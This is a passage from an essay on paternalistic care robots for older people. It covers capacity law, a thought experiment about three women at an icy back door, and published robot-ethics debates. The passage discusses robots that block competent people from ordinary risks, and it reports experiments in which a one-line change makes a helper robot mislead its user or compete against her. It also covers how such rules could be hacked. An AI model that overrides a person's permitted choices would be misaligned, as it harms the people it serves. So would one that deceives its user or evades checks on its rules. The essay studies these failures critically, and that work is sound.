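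A refusal may be milder than a block if Mohammed can get the bag himself. If he cannot walk to the next room, the refusal stops him as completely as a blocked doorway would, which is why Dworkin's definition includes omissions. The home's ban on smoking is a better reason to refuse, because it can protect other residents from smoke and fire. But that is a reason to object when he lights a cigarette indoors, not to withhold the bag. The robot could bring him the bag, remind him of the rule and offer to call someone who can take him outside.

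## Competent older adults and the right to take risks

Whether the robot should have brought Mohammed his bag depends partly on whether he was able to make that decision for himself. Most arguments against stopping people from taking risks apply only to competent adults, and competence is the capacity to make a particular decision at a particular time. A woman can be capable of deciding to walk in her garden but not of deciding to sell her house. She can also lose the capacity to make a decision between breakfast and evening.

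### A test for one decision at one time

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, turns this idea into a legal test. The law presumes that a person has capacity, so anyone who thinks otherwise has to show that she is unable to make the decision and that an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain is the cause. Dementia, brain damage and even a toxic confusional state that clears up in a few days can qualify. Someone who chooses badly because she is stubborn or in a hurry still has capacity.

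A person is unable to make a decision if she cannot do one of the following:

- understand the information that bears on it
- retain that information for long enough to decide
- weigh the information or use it in deciding
- communicate the decision, by any means

The test concerns how an adult decides. If she can do these four things, she may make a choice that everyone around her thinks eccentric or irrational, and that choice alone is not evidence that she lacks capacity. Before concluding that she cannot decide, other people must take every practicable step to help her. The government's notes on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* suggest finding surroundings where she is comfortable, or bringing in an expert to help her express her views.

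Few of these judgements need a doctor. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* guide from the mental health charity Mind explains that consent to medical treatment may call for a health professional, but friends and family can assess capacity for straightforward, everyday decisions. Going into the garden is a decision of this everyday kind.

Northern Ireland's own Act, passed in 2016, adds that the person must be able to "appreciate" the relevant information. This draws attention to someone who can repeat that the step is icy but does not accept that she could slip on it. An English assessor would probably identify the same person by asking whether she can weigh the information, and the UK Supreme Court treated the two tests as materially the same in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026).

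### Three walks to an icy garden

Suppose three women, all aged 84, live alone in identical houses. Overnight rain has frozen into clear ice on each back step. At eight in the morning, each woman gets up from the kitchen table and walks toward the back door at half a metre per second, looking at the bird table outside.

Joan heard the forecast and has put on shoes with ice grips to go out and fill the bird feeder. Margaret also wants to fill the feeder, but she went to bed before the rain and doesn't know the step is icy. Irene has dementia, and her capacity fluctuates. This morning she is on her way to meet her children from school, although they are in their fifties.

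| | Joan | Margaret | Irene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and gaze | Identical | Identical | Identical |
| Simulated result | Reaches the ice | Reaches the ice | Reaches the ice |
| Engine's response | Blocks the door | Blocks the door | Blocks the door |
| Knows about the ice | Yes | No | Perhaps, if someone has just told her |
| Can weigh the risk | Yes | Yes, once she knows | Not this morning |
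| What would help her | A clear way through | A warning | Company, and a call to someone she knows |

The NAO's engine uses only the first row of the table, so it treats the three alike. Engineers could not fix this by adjusting a threshold, because any threshold that let Joan through would also let Irene through.

Including the probability of harm and the cost of a stop does not separate the three cases either. Suppose the chance of a fall on the ice is one in ten and the other figures are the same as for the rug. Then p × S × e = 0.1 × 50 × 0.85 = 4.25, against a cost of 1 for the stop, so the rule favours blocking all three. Joan's real risk is lower because she has grips on her shoes, but the robot would need to look at her shoes to detect them.

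Shadow's estimate of what a person can see does not help here, because nobody can see clear ice from the kitchen. Shadow would treat all three women as unaware of the ice, which is correct only for Margaret. Joan knew about it from the radio.

The simplest way for a robot to find out whether someone knows about a risk is to mention it: "there's ice on the step". Joan answers that she knows. Margaret, who didn't know, stops, and can then decide for herself, as Joan can, whether to go back for a stick, walk out anyway or stay in. Not knowing about the ice was no sign that she lacked capacity. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody may conclude that a person cannot decide until she has had the relevant information. If Margaret did not hear the warning, briefly blocking her way would be like Mill's example of seizing someone who is about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to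 warn him.

Irene's case is harder. She may say "yes, yes" out of politeness, so an open question such as "what will you do about the ice?" would be more useful. Joan would mention her grips. If Irene replies that the children are waiting, she has probably not weighed the risk. That is a reason for the robot to fetch someone who knows her, but it is not an assessment. People are supposed to help her decide in comfortable surroundings, and a doorway blocked by a machine is not comfortable. Being stopped may also make her more confused than she was at the table.

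On another morning Irene might say that she knows it is slippery and will hold the rail. She then has the capacity to decide to take this walk, despite her diagnosis, and the robot should let her pass as it did Joan.

The law rules out judging a person's capacity by age, appearance or unjustified assumptions based on their condition. Age would also be a poor test in practice. Suppose one in five 84-year-old women lacked the capacity to make a particular decision on a given morning. A robot that blocked all of them would stop four competent women for each one who lacked capacity. An age test would also fail to stop a 50-year-old man who was confused after a blow to the head. Age may help predict how badly a bone will break, so it is relevant to S, the severity of the harm, but it is very weak evidence of who is entitled to decide.

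### Restraint under the Act

The Act's definition of restraint fits a blocking robot well. According to the notes on section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, restraint includes using or threatening force against someone who resists, and restricting a person's freedom of movement whether or not she resists. One example in the notes is pulling someone away from the road. A NAO standing in Irene's doorway restricts her movement even if it never touches her.

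A carer may restrain a person who lacks capacity if the carer reasonably believes that this is necessary to prevent harm to her. The restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, and the carer must reduce it as the danger falls. This resembles the rule p × S × e > C, which multiplies likelihood by severity. But the Act allows this weighing only after someone has reasonably concluded that the person lacks capacity, so it does not protect anyone who restrains Joan, however large S is.

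For Irene, the Act also requires people to consider whether a less restrictive option would work. The robot could bring her coat, suggest the front path if someone has gritted it, or walk beside her and ring her daughter. It should stand in the doorway only if none of these would work. If the ice has melted by noon, stopping her is no longer justified.

The Act's requirement of belief is hard to meet here, because the Act assumes a person who is present, sees what is happening and forms a reasonable view of it. Irene's daughter may have switched the robot on in November, after a bad week, and be asleep twenty miles away when it blocks the door in January. Her view of Irene's capacity is then two months old, but capacity is supposed to be judged for the particular decision at the time it is made. The robot would have to reach the daughter or a neighbour before anyone could hold the required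 belief, and it might have time only to say "wait a moment" and dial.

A robot that blocked Irene all winter would also raise the question of whether it had deprived her of her liberty. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects people from being deprived of their liberty without a lawful procedure. Under the "acid test" that British courts applied from 2014, a person who lacked the capacity to agree to her living arrangements was deprived of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. A robot that watched Irene all day and kept her indoors would have come close to meeting both conditions.

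The UK Supreme Court overruled that test on 2 June 2026. The judges held that a deprivation of liberty differs from a restriction in degree, and that the whole situation matters, including the type of measure, how long it lasts, its effects and how it is carried out. Government guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), adds that greater restrictions would be needed for a deprivation in someone's own home. The state must also bear some responsibility for the confinement, as it might if a council had supplied the robot. Stopping Irene once at an icy step would be a restriction, but if the robot turned her back every day while she tried to push past it, that would be much harder to describe as only a restriction.

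The ruling also gives weight to how people like Irene feel about their situation. Someone without legal capacity can still give valid consent to her arrangements if she understands them at a basic level and can show whether she is happy with them. The court had heard that, under the old test, more than 400,000 people across the United Kingdom counted as deprived of their liberty, some of whom were content. Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, three charities that intervened in the case, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*.

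A blocking robot makes their alarm easy to understand. If it has turned Irene back forty times, she may stop trying the door, and she will then look content to others. The guidance warns staff about this and says they should ask "how do we know what this individual actually understands and wants?" rather than whether she complies. It counts attempts to leave and pushing staff away as objections. A robot's log could record the same signs, and whoever reads it should worry if forty blocked attempts are followed by none.

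### Autonomy ahead of safety

The law gives competent people the final say over their own risks, but it doesn't give robot designers a reason to welcome that. Sorell and Draper (2014) offer one in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*. They were working on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the mobile robot Care-O-bot as a home companion for frail and isolated older people. Their ethical framework puts the user's autonomy above every other value, including safety and social contact.

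The argument starts from younger adults. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for meals and laundry, but that does not entitle her to choose his friends. A forgetful forty-year-old, or one who walks badly after an accident, still makes her own decisions. Anyone who wants to treat older people differently must therefore show that something about old age removes the ability to decide, and stiff joints and a worse memory for names do not. Older people with decision-making capacity have the same right as others to make their own mistakes and take the consequences.

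Sorell and Draper also suggest that a user may have to be free to decide what counts as an emergency. For Joan, this would remove the label "dangerous" from the map that someone else gave the robot. She might decide that a fall is an emergency but an icy step is not.

They limit this priority to people with capacity, so it settles Joan's case but not Irene's. The older idea of "dignity of risk" applies more widely. Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, made the phrase known in a 1972 essay, after seeing services in Scandinavia that let disabled people travel, work and make mistakes. He argued that protecting someone from every ordinary risk is demeaning, however kind the motive, and leaves her less able to live in a world that is not safe.

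Campaigners for older people have since taken up the phrase. Perske was thinking of people who needed experience in order to develop, which doesn't describe Joan, who is 84. But his argument about dignity does apply to older people, including those who might fail a legal test of capacity, as some of the people he wrote about would have. Irene should still be able to take some risks on mornings when she cannot weigh them. If she wants to stand in the cold garden for five minutes in her coat, holding someone's arm, the danger is small and the walk is still worth something to her.

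The slide toward "authoritarian robotics" that Sharkey and Sharkey feared could plausibly result from how companies respond to accidents. If Joan fell on her step, there would be a hospital record and perhaps a claim against the manufacturer, but if she gave up a walk, nobody would record it. A company that revises its settings after each recorded accident will therefore tend to make its robots more restrictive, so that they intervene first because of ice, then wet leaves, and then dusk.

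The roboticist Prescott, in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes*, criticizes the role slippery-slope arguments have played in the debate on care robots. Such arguments depend heavily on how likely the slide is. If the maker of a blocking robot had to publish the number of stops per household each month, a rising figure would show the slide while there was still time to reverse it.

In another paper from 2012, *Granny and the robots*, Sharkey and Sharkey are more hopeful. They distinguish machines that handle an older person, which may make her feel like an object, from machines that she controls. A robotic wheelchair that came when she called and took her to the toilet would spare her a long wait for a nurse. But they also ask whether a robot she controls should obey if she asks it to throw her off the balcony.

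A robot can refuse to throw a woman off a balcony without judging her capacity, because it would be the one doing the throwing, and no one of any age has a right to another's help in ending their life. The case therefore doesn't test how much autonomy to allow her. Joan, at the back door, is asking for much less. She will walk out herself and only needs the robot to stay out of the doorway.

### What residents, relatives and staff say

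Families and care staff, who have to deal with the broken hip, often weigh these things differently. Draper and Sorell (2017), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, tested the framework on 21 focus groups of older people and carers in Britain, France and the Netherlands. The participants agreed that autonomy should come first, except where safety was at risk. That exception is large for a robot whose only job is to watch for danger. Participants in the project also saw persuasion as a skill only humans have, which counts against leaving a robot to talk Irene out of her walk.

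*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* examines the exception more closely. The researchers interviewed 23 people connected with one Swiss nursing home: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They asked about a robot that would fetch residents for therapy, walk with them and hand them over. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, participants said what mattered to them at each stage and then picked three cards from a set of 14 values. Two group discussions followed, and in one, residents met a real robot.

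Autonomy ranked above care when a resident refused therapy. Everyone wanted her refusal to stand, though all the groups except the residents wanted the robot to encourage her first. One relative said that the robot "should motivate but not decide".

Answers were different for the walk back from therapy. Some residents wanted to go back by themselves, one because she did not want to burden the robot. A caregiver objected that some residents cannot judge the danger, that accidents happen, and that staff then cannot find the person, concluding, "In this case, safety comes first." Two of the three relatives wanted the robot to show some authority, as long as it was polite.

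The difference makes sense because a missed therapy session does harm slowly and there is another one next week, but a fall in a corridor cannot be undone. The caregiver was also talking about residents who lack the capacity to assess the danger, and restricting them for that reason is close to what the Act already allows. It becomes a problem when staff extend the same reasoning to every resident, which a robot with one setting for the whole corridor would do automatically.

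The remark about finding people raises a separate argument, that staff who spend half an hour searching for one resident are not looking after the others, so the risk she takes also affects them. This is a fair complaint, but it is a much better reason to tell staff where she is going than to block her. The researchers propose a similar compromise, in which the robot discusses the walk with the resident, accepts her decision and notifies the staff, who can step in if they need to.

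Their compromise reduces residents' privacy somewhat, and a competent resident may not want the staff to know about every walk. Professionals also disagreed about privacy in an earlier study that the paper reviews, in which care workers and medical staff considered a robot that filmed an older woman in the bathroom in case she fell. When she asked it to stop filming, the medical staff were inclined to respect that at once, but the care workers thought they needed the pictures to do their job.

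The same Swiss participants suggested an alternative to blocking that the Bristol and Extremadura experiments did not test. A therapist said that residents often stop and say they feel dizzy, and that the robot should be sturdy enough to lean on. A robot beside Joan with a handle at the right height would make her walk safer while leaving her to decide whether to go. Sorell and Draper likewise suspect that a mixture of simple devices may serve older people better than one elaborate machine. For an icy step, it would be hard to do better than a handrail, a light and a bucket of grit.

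Twenty-three people in one nursing home or clinic cannot establish what older people in general want, and none of them had lived with a robot that blocked their way.

### A wheelchair that will not hit the wall

At least one kind of machine that overrules older people has been tested with them. Care homes sometimes refuse powered wheelchairs to residents with cognitive impairment, who may run into walls or other residents. At the University of Toronto, Tuck-Voon How, Rosalie Wang and Alex Mihailidis built an add-on with a camera that prevents the chair from hitting an obstacle, whatever the driver does with the joystick, and plays spoken prompts to help the driver steer around it. In a study published in 2013, older adults with cognitive impairment drove an obstacle course with and without the system.

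Only two people completed the trials. With the system on, they had fewer collisions and found driving less demanding, but they did not finish the course any faster. This shows that the idea can work, but the trials were far too small to show how often it would fail or whether people would still tolerate it after a month.

The case for this override is much stronger than the case for blocking Joan. The chair's camera only has to detect an object directly in front of it, without any prediction of where people are going or judgment of what they know. The driver can still move in every other direction. The person at risk is often someone else, such as a man with a walking frame coming the other way. And if the home would otherwise not allow a resident to drive, the override gives her more freedom by letting her move around by herself.

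None of that applies to a competent driver who can already use an ordinary chair. A chair that stops for everything close by would keep her from pulling up to a table or nudging a door open. She should be able to switch the feature off, and its benefit to residents with dementia doesn't justify making it permanent on her chair.

### Agreeing beforehand to be stopped

Joan might still want a robot that stops her sometimes. She may know that she is careless before her first cup of tea. She could then give standing consent, which means agreeing in advance that the robot may stop her in situations she has named, and keeping the right to withdraw. Hers might read like this:

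- When the outdoor thermometer shows zero or below and I am heading for the back door, tell me so.
- If I have not answered by the time I get there, stand in the doorway for up to 20 seconds.
- If I say "I know", move, and do not ask again that day.
- This ends on 31 March unless I renew it.

The agreement removes the charge of paternalism and also makes the robot's job easier, because it can read a thermometer instead of inferring what Joan knows or how much she minds being stopped. If there are 30 frosty mornings in a winter and she goes out once on each, the robot stops her at most 30 times, compared with about 4,400 stops a year for the home robot imagined earlier. Some of those 30 will be false alarms, on mornings when the step is dry, but she accepted them when she chose the rule.

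Some evidence suggests that people feel more in control of a robot when they set its rules themselves. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine four household robots and rate out of five how much in control they would feel. Compared with a robot the user steers by remote control, one that acts by itself on a program the user taught it scored about 0.9 points lower, and one that acts by itself on the manufacturer's program scored about 1.9 points lower. Participants also wanted more control as the risks rose, a finding relevant to any designer's proposal to take control away because the stakes are high.

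Those 21 people were aged between 18 and 34 and were answering a survey, so the numbers are only a hint about Joan. Studies of older people point the same way. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reviews research in which many older people preferred software that waits for them to ask. Some liked it to take the initiative, such as by sending exercise reminders, but they insisted on being able to turn that off and also wanted a way to switch off the whole system.

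If Joan signs the agreement about the robot in the week after a fall, while her son is talking about care homes, she may be agreeing to calm him down. Under the 2026 guidance, staff asking people what they want should watch for fear of consequences, perceived pressure and the wish not to be a burden, and all three are likely here. Someone other than her son should go through the options with her, including having no stops at all.

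Agreements can also become outdated, since Joan may buy better shoes or her eyesight may get worse. The draft code that the UK Supreme Court considered in the Northern Ireland case offers a useful model, although it concerns a person's whole living arrangements. Under the code, officials would review a person's consent to confinement at least once a year, and again whenever her wishes change. A robot's permissions to stop Joan can expire much sooner, and if she forgets to renew one, the robot should stop her less often.

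Suppose that Joan, knowing how impatient she is, asks the robot in October to stay in the doorway in January even if she argues with it. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. His crew knew what the Sirens were and could see that he was under their influence, whereas the robot would have only Joan's instruction to move to go on. She might be acting on the impulse she foresaw, or she might have seen her neighbour lying on the path. Since the robot cannot tell which, it should move. The 20-second wait already gives her most of what she wanted, which was a chance to think again.

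Irene could also make an agreement on a morning when she has the capacity to do so. It would be good evidence of what she wants at other times, and the 2026 guidance asks staff to consider previously expressed wishes. But it cannot settle the matter by itself if she is now at the door, in tears and pushing at the robot, because her distress counts as well. A machine should not be choosing between her earlier agreement and what she wants now.

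Someone who knows her has to do that, and the law lets her choose the person in advance. She can appoint an attorney to decide for her once she lacks capacity, and the attorney's valid decision takes priority over a carer's judgement about restraint. The attorney's telephone number may therefore be the most useful line in Irene's agreement. When the robot finds her confused at the back door one morning, it can ring the attorney, tell Irene who is on the line, and walk with her while they talk.

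## Whether a harm-preventing robot is an ethical agent, and whether to build one

A robot that rings Irene's attorney leaves the decision to a person, but the Bristol robots decided by themselves whom to block. Their designers called them ethical. Critics objected to the word, and some argued that nobody should use such machines.

Most people in this debate rely on a scheme devised by James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent:

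- An ethical impact agent does good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. One example is a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. A cash machine has to pay out the right amount, and an aircraft warns its pilots when they are near the ground.
- An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict.
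- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentions of its own, as a normal adult does.

Moor says an explicit agent acts "from" ethics and not merely according to it. A cash machine behaves honestly, but nothing in its program represents honesty. In 2007 Moor thought explicit ethical robots were still in the future, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents might sometimes be a matter of degree. The scheme is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value to regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

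### How much "minimally ethical" claims

Winfield, Blum and Liu called their e-puck robot "minimally ethical". In the Robohub article *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield answered "not very". He still classed the robot as an explicit agent, because it simulates the consequences of its actions and then applies rules to choose an action. He relied on the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who had read the paper and pointed out that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. The robot therefore takes account of one kind of moral consideration, even if it cannot choose the right action all things considered.

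Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, puts the same robot in a lower category. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), she suggests that it is an implicit agent, closer to a cash machine, because it handles only one situation and cannot justify its decisions.

Sharkey's reading fits Moor's definition better. The e-puck explicitly ranks people above robots, but Moor also required an explicit agent to handle a variety of situations and resolve conflicts. The e-puck handled only one hazard, and it dithered when two proxy humans needed help at once. The later NAO, with its readable rules and log of reasons, comes closer to an explicit agent, though only in an arena with two tables.

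A more basic objection is that a programmed robot makes no moral judgements. When Elektor, an electronics magazine, put this to Winfield, he replied that programmed behaviour can still be ethical. He said that his robots, unlike adults, cannot choose whether to behave well. Hutt (2016), in *How to build an ethical robot*, quotes him calling such a machine an "ethical zombie".

On this view, most of the charge is correct, and the only claim left is that good conduct does not require a chooser. Moor points out that a chess program plays chess without consciousness or free will, which supports this claim. The comparison works for the woman at the hole, who is unhurt whatever goes on inside the robot. It works less well for Joan at her back door, because chess has an agreed test of success, whereas people disagree about whether stopping her would be a success.

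Sharkey reports a stricter test from Keith Miller, Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky, who say that to make ethical decisions a machine must sense the world, score how acceptable the situation is, and reprogram itself to do better next time. The e-puck does the first two but keeps no record of its past decisions. The test is reasonable for a moral learner, but a robot that rewrote its own rules would invalidate any proof engineers had made about those rules.

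### Is it just safety engineering?

The best-known critique comes from Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, two philosophers of technology at Delft. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), they examine six reasons researchers give for building machines with moral reasoning, one of which is that such machines would prevent harm. They reply that many machines can hurt people, and that engineers have always dealt with this by adding safety features or limiting where people use the machine. Lawn mowers have blade guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres.

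They say that a robot built to prevent harm is a safe robot, and that its makers should call it "safe" rather than "moral." Calling it "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them, which may help to sell it. They propose a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning skills, while research continues.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) answers each reason separately. In his contribution, Winfield imagines a child absorbed in her phone and about to walk into a hole in the pavement. If you stop her, you keep her safe, and you also do something good because you act out of care for her. He grants that robots have no intentions, but argues that their designers do and that the robot puts those good intentions into practice.

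Winfield's test is too broad. It makes a lift door with a sensor as moral as an e-puck, since the engineer who installed the sensor also meant well. A better test is whether the machine protects people from dangers it did not create by interfering with their movements. A consequence engine does this when it keeps someone out of a hole, whereas a blade guard only protects people from the mower itself. A mower built on the same principle as a consequence engine would follow its owner around the garden and stop her from climbing a ladder. Its designers would have to decide when she may climb, which the designers of a blade guard do not.

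Fabio Fossa gives the example of a patient who is very weak but whose judgement is sound. A robot feeds her without ever hurting her. When she decides to stop eating and let herself die, the robot keeps feeding her. Nothing unsafe has happened, but the robot has wronged her, or at least its designers have.

Fossa's case shows that a robot can be safe and still treat someone badly, but not that the robot needs to reason about morality. Its designers could add a rule that it stops when a patient of sound judgement refuses, and someone else could assess her judgement. In Moor's terms, the robot would still be an implicit ethical agent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept this, provided that "safe" included respecting a refusal.

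Their moratorium is harder to defend. Winfield called it premature because nobody had started to develop such robots commercially, but that is a weak objection, since a pause does little harm while there is nothing to sell. A bigger problem is that it covers only robots described as having ethical reasoning skills, so a company could avoid it by selling the machine that blocks Joan's doorway as a fall-prevention device. A rule about what robots may do to people would be more useful.

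### Praise, blame and who should decide

In *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, Sharkey (2017) borrows an example from Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller. A person who holds a door open for someone carrying a package is being kind, but an automatic door that opens for them is not. Likewise, Sharkey says, nobody could legitimately praise or blame Winfield's robots for their rescues. She traces human morality partly to biology. Mammals feel pain and fear for themselves and extend that concern to their young and companions, whereas a robot would not suffer if someone took off one of its wheels.

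She concludes from this that robots should not make decisions that restrict people's freedom, including a robot carer's decision about when to stop an older person from doing something risky.

Her opponents agree with much of this. Vanderelst and Winfield write that responsibility must always lie with human beings. In a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson say they are glad their machines are not full ethical agents, because they want any blame to fall on the people who design and build the machines. Moor thinks robots might learn from praise and punishment, as people do, but that repairing a malfunctioning robot is more direct.

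People still disagree about whether a machine that cannot be responsible may make decisions. Nobody objects to an automatic door deciding when to close, and Sharkey's explanation is that moral competence matters in ambiguous situations, where someone has to interpret what people are doing. She doubts that keeping a proxy human out of a hole is such a situation, since the robot has to understand only its physical surroundings.

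She is right about the arena, but a home is different. Joan, Margaret and Irene walk to the same door at the same speed, and the robot can tell them apart only by understanding what each of them knows and can weigh. Her objection therefore applies much more strongly to a home robot than to the experiments that prompted it.

Keeping robots out of such decisions has drawbacks. Fossa notes that machines programmed to stop whenever they meet a moral question would no longer work autonomously. The Andersons add that there are too few carers, so without a robot a person may have no one to help. But Sharkey objects to decisions that restrict freedom, and a robot that says "there's ice on the step" or telephones a neighbour restricts it very little, so her position allows most of the help that Joan could use.

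Moor is much more hopeful about ethical robots, but he sets a similar limit. A robot might be competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she would probably want to decide for herself, and with good reason. He also pointed out that a robot obeying Asimov's first law might interfere with many of its owner's plans, because most plans involve some risk.

### Three robots and one line of code

In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield used the Bristol design to make a case against it. They imagined a woman playing a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of two cups. Her robot, Walter, can see the ball with X-ray vision. Walter points out the right cup and stops her when she is about to choose the wrong one.

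For the laboratory version they used two NAOs and replaced the cups with two large buttons on the floor, which a player pressed by walking onto them. One NAO played the woman, who did not know which button was right. The other was the assistant, and the experimenters told it the answer. About once a second, it simulated five actions:

- do nothing
- walk to the left button
- walk to the right button
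- point to the left button
- point to the right button

The robot guessed which button she was heading for from the direction she was moving. Its simulation assumed that if it pointed to a button, she would abandon her own choice and go to that one. In the rescue experiments, the robot could only choose where to stand, whereas pointing let it help without getting in her way.

The robot scored each simulated outcome with the same formula as before, but with the distance from the wrong button as the input. One line of code then determined whose score counted.

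| Version | The line that differs | She heads for the correct button | She heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Her score | Robot leaves her alone | Robot points to the correct one, and she switches |
| Competitor | The robot's own score | Robot goes there itself and blocks her | Robot goes to the correct one and lets her lose |
| Saboteur | Her score with a minus sign | Robot points to the wrong one, and she switches | Robot does nothing |

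A player scores about 0.08 for reaching the wrong button and almost 1 for reaching the correct one. The minus sign turns these scores into −0.08 and −1, so the saboteur prefers the outcome in which the player loses. Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs of each combination and call the result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming need the same ability to predict people.

The experiment also shows the same gap in the formula as the heart-pill example. Suppose the buttons are 2 metres apart, and the competitor stops her half a metre short of the correct one. She is still at least 1.5 metres from the wrong button, so her score is above 0.999, although the robot has taken her prize. The helper version happened not to cause such a loss, but if it had, its score would not have taken the loss into account.

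The sabotage also depended on the woman being programmed to trust Walter. A real player might stop following its advice after losing twice. That wariness may not protect people at home, where the robot might mislead someone only once, or where its user might have trouble remembering that it had done so before.

### The protections they considered

In the 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, as long as laws governed their use. In the 2018 conference paper, they report the same experiments but conclude that, even with strong governance, the risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots, such as driverless cars. Winfield announced his change of mind on Robohub, in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*.

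The paper considers three ways in which the rules could go wrong.

| Danger | Protection considered | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer secretly builds in behaviour that exploits users | Ethical standards such as BS 8611, and the damage to its reputation if caught | No technical step would prevent it |
| A user or support engineer chooses bad settings, by mistake or on purpose | No adjustable ethics settings at all | The best protection against this danger, but no defence against hackers |
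| A hacker changes the rules | Strong encryption, or a secure server that authenticates the rules | Unlikely to stop a determined attacker, who could steal the keys |

Winfield had earlier put his hopes in the server, which would issue a cryptographic "ethics ticket" that the robot needed to use its ethical functions. A robot that failed the check would shut down in the 2016 version, but in the 2018 version it would keep working without its ethical rules.

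Winfield has continued to work on the subject without recommending that anyone deploy such robots. In Poulsen and colleagues, he described his research as a scientific attempt to model moral behaviour and said he was sceptical about using the results in the real world. He said in the title of his Cranfield talk (Winfield, 2025) that we probably shouldn't make ethical robots, but in the talk he still presented the e-puck as an ethical robot facing a dilemma. He discussed new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics on Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026).

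### Is the ethical layer the danger?

The saboteur changed a line in the evaluator, but misleading the woman also required predicting where she was heading and how she would respond to a pointing arm. The simulator made both predictions. If an engineer removed the ethical rules but left the simulator, an attacker could still make the robot mislead people by adding one line.

Vanderelst and Winfield accept that robots without explicit ethics can also be hacked, but argue that an ethical robot is much easier to turn into a weapon because its behaviour depends on a small number of rules. This is true when the comparison is with a robot that has only reflexes, since the attacker would have to build the predictor too, but not when it is with a robot that plans its route around people. The e-puck that travelled down the crowded corridor was trying only to reach the far end, but its scoring included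 a large penalty for unsafe actions. If someone turned that penalty into a reward, the robot would seek out the people it had been avoiding.

Vanderelst and Winfield's argument is weaker for cars, their own example, than for the home of an older person. A driverless car has to predict what pedestrians will do to avoid hitting them, whether or not anyone gives it ethical rules, so leaving the rules out would remove little of the danger. In a home, the robot may have a predictor only because of the rules. A robot that fetches things can manage with a map and obstacle avoidance, and the main reason to add a model of what Joan has noticed, wants and is likely to do would be to protect her. Vanderelst and Winfield note that the better a robot understands people's weaknesses and emotions, the more that understanding can be abused.

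Putting the rules in a few lines also helps the defender, because an engineer can compare those lines with a verified copy. This is much harder when values are spread across a large learned model. An attacker who controls the whole program does not need the ethical layer and could drive the robot into the doorway directly. The single line matters most when someone can reach the robot's settings but not the rest of its software, and fixed rules work well against that person.

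How much harm a corrupted robot can do also depends on its body. A robot as small and slow as a NAO could mislead Joan or trip her, but it could not restrain her. A hacker who rewrote all of the robot's rules could not make its motors stronger, so for a robot that doesn't need strength, weak motors are a better safeguard than encryption.

### Rules that Joan can change

Fixed rules would keep both the hacker and Joan from changing the robot's ethics settings. Her standing consent, which lets the robot stop her on frosty mornings until the end of March, is the kind of adjustable setting that Vanderelst and Winfield want to remove. Without it, the manufacturer would decide when the robot should stop her and every other customer.

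Adam Poulsen, the lead author of the joint reply, proposes a compromise in which the robot's safety limits are fixed and it adapts to its user within them. For example, an autonomous wheelchair would let an impatient user take over the steering, but lock the user out if it is about to collide with something. He reports a study with 102 participants in which a care robot that adapted to its user's values proved acceptable and usable.

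This suits a wheelchair, which could hit other people, but Poulsen would also always put well-being before pleasure. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had asked what a robot should do when an older person at home wants a fourth glass of wine, and Poulsen's ordering would decide this without anyone asking her. Erica Neely, a philosopher who also contributed to the reply, says the answer depends on what the robot is for. If it only extends its owner's reach, like a grabber on a pole, it should bring the wine. If she has asked it to look after her health, it probably should not. Neely adds that patients may refuse treatment, and that in palliative care the wine might do more good than harm.

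A home robot could instead let Joan reduce its interference at any time just by telling it to, while any increase would need her confirmation and would expire. Fixed limits would apply to every setting, such as never locking a door and never standing in a doorway for more than 20 seconds. An intruder who got into her settings could then make the robot block a doorway for up to 20 seconds at a time, or cancel the stops she had asked for. Cancelling them would leave Joan where she was before she had the robot, but it could be dangerous for Irene, so the robot should tell Irene's attorney whenever Irene's settings change.

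The authentication server would need careful design too. A robot that shuts down when the check fails might do so in the doorway. It would be better for the robot to move aside and lose only its permission to block people, so that it could still warn Joan about the ice during an internet outage.

Joan also needs a way to check her robot's current rules. In Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield says that an older person should be able to ask a care robot "what would you do if I fell down?" and get a plain answer. A consequence engine can simulate the fall and report the action it would choose. Joan could ask what it would do if she said "I know" at the back door, before agreeing to the arrangement and again in January. If someone had changed the line that scores the outcomes, the answer would probably change, because the same line produces it. A more careful attacker could fake the answers, so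 someone other than Joan should occasionally walk to the door and see whether the robot moves.
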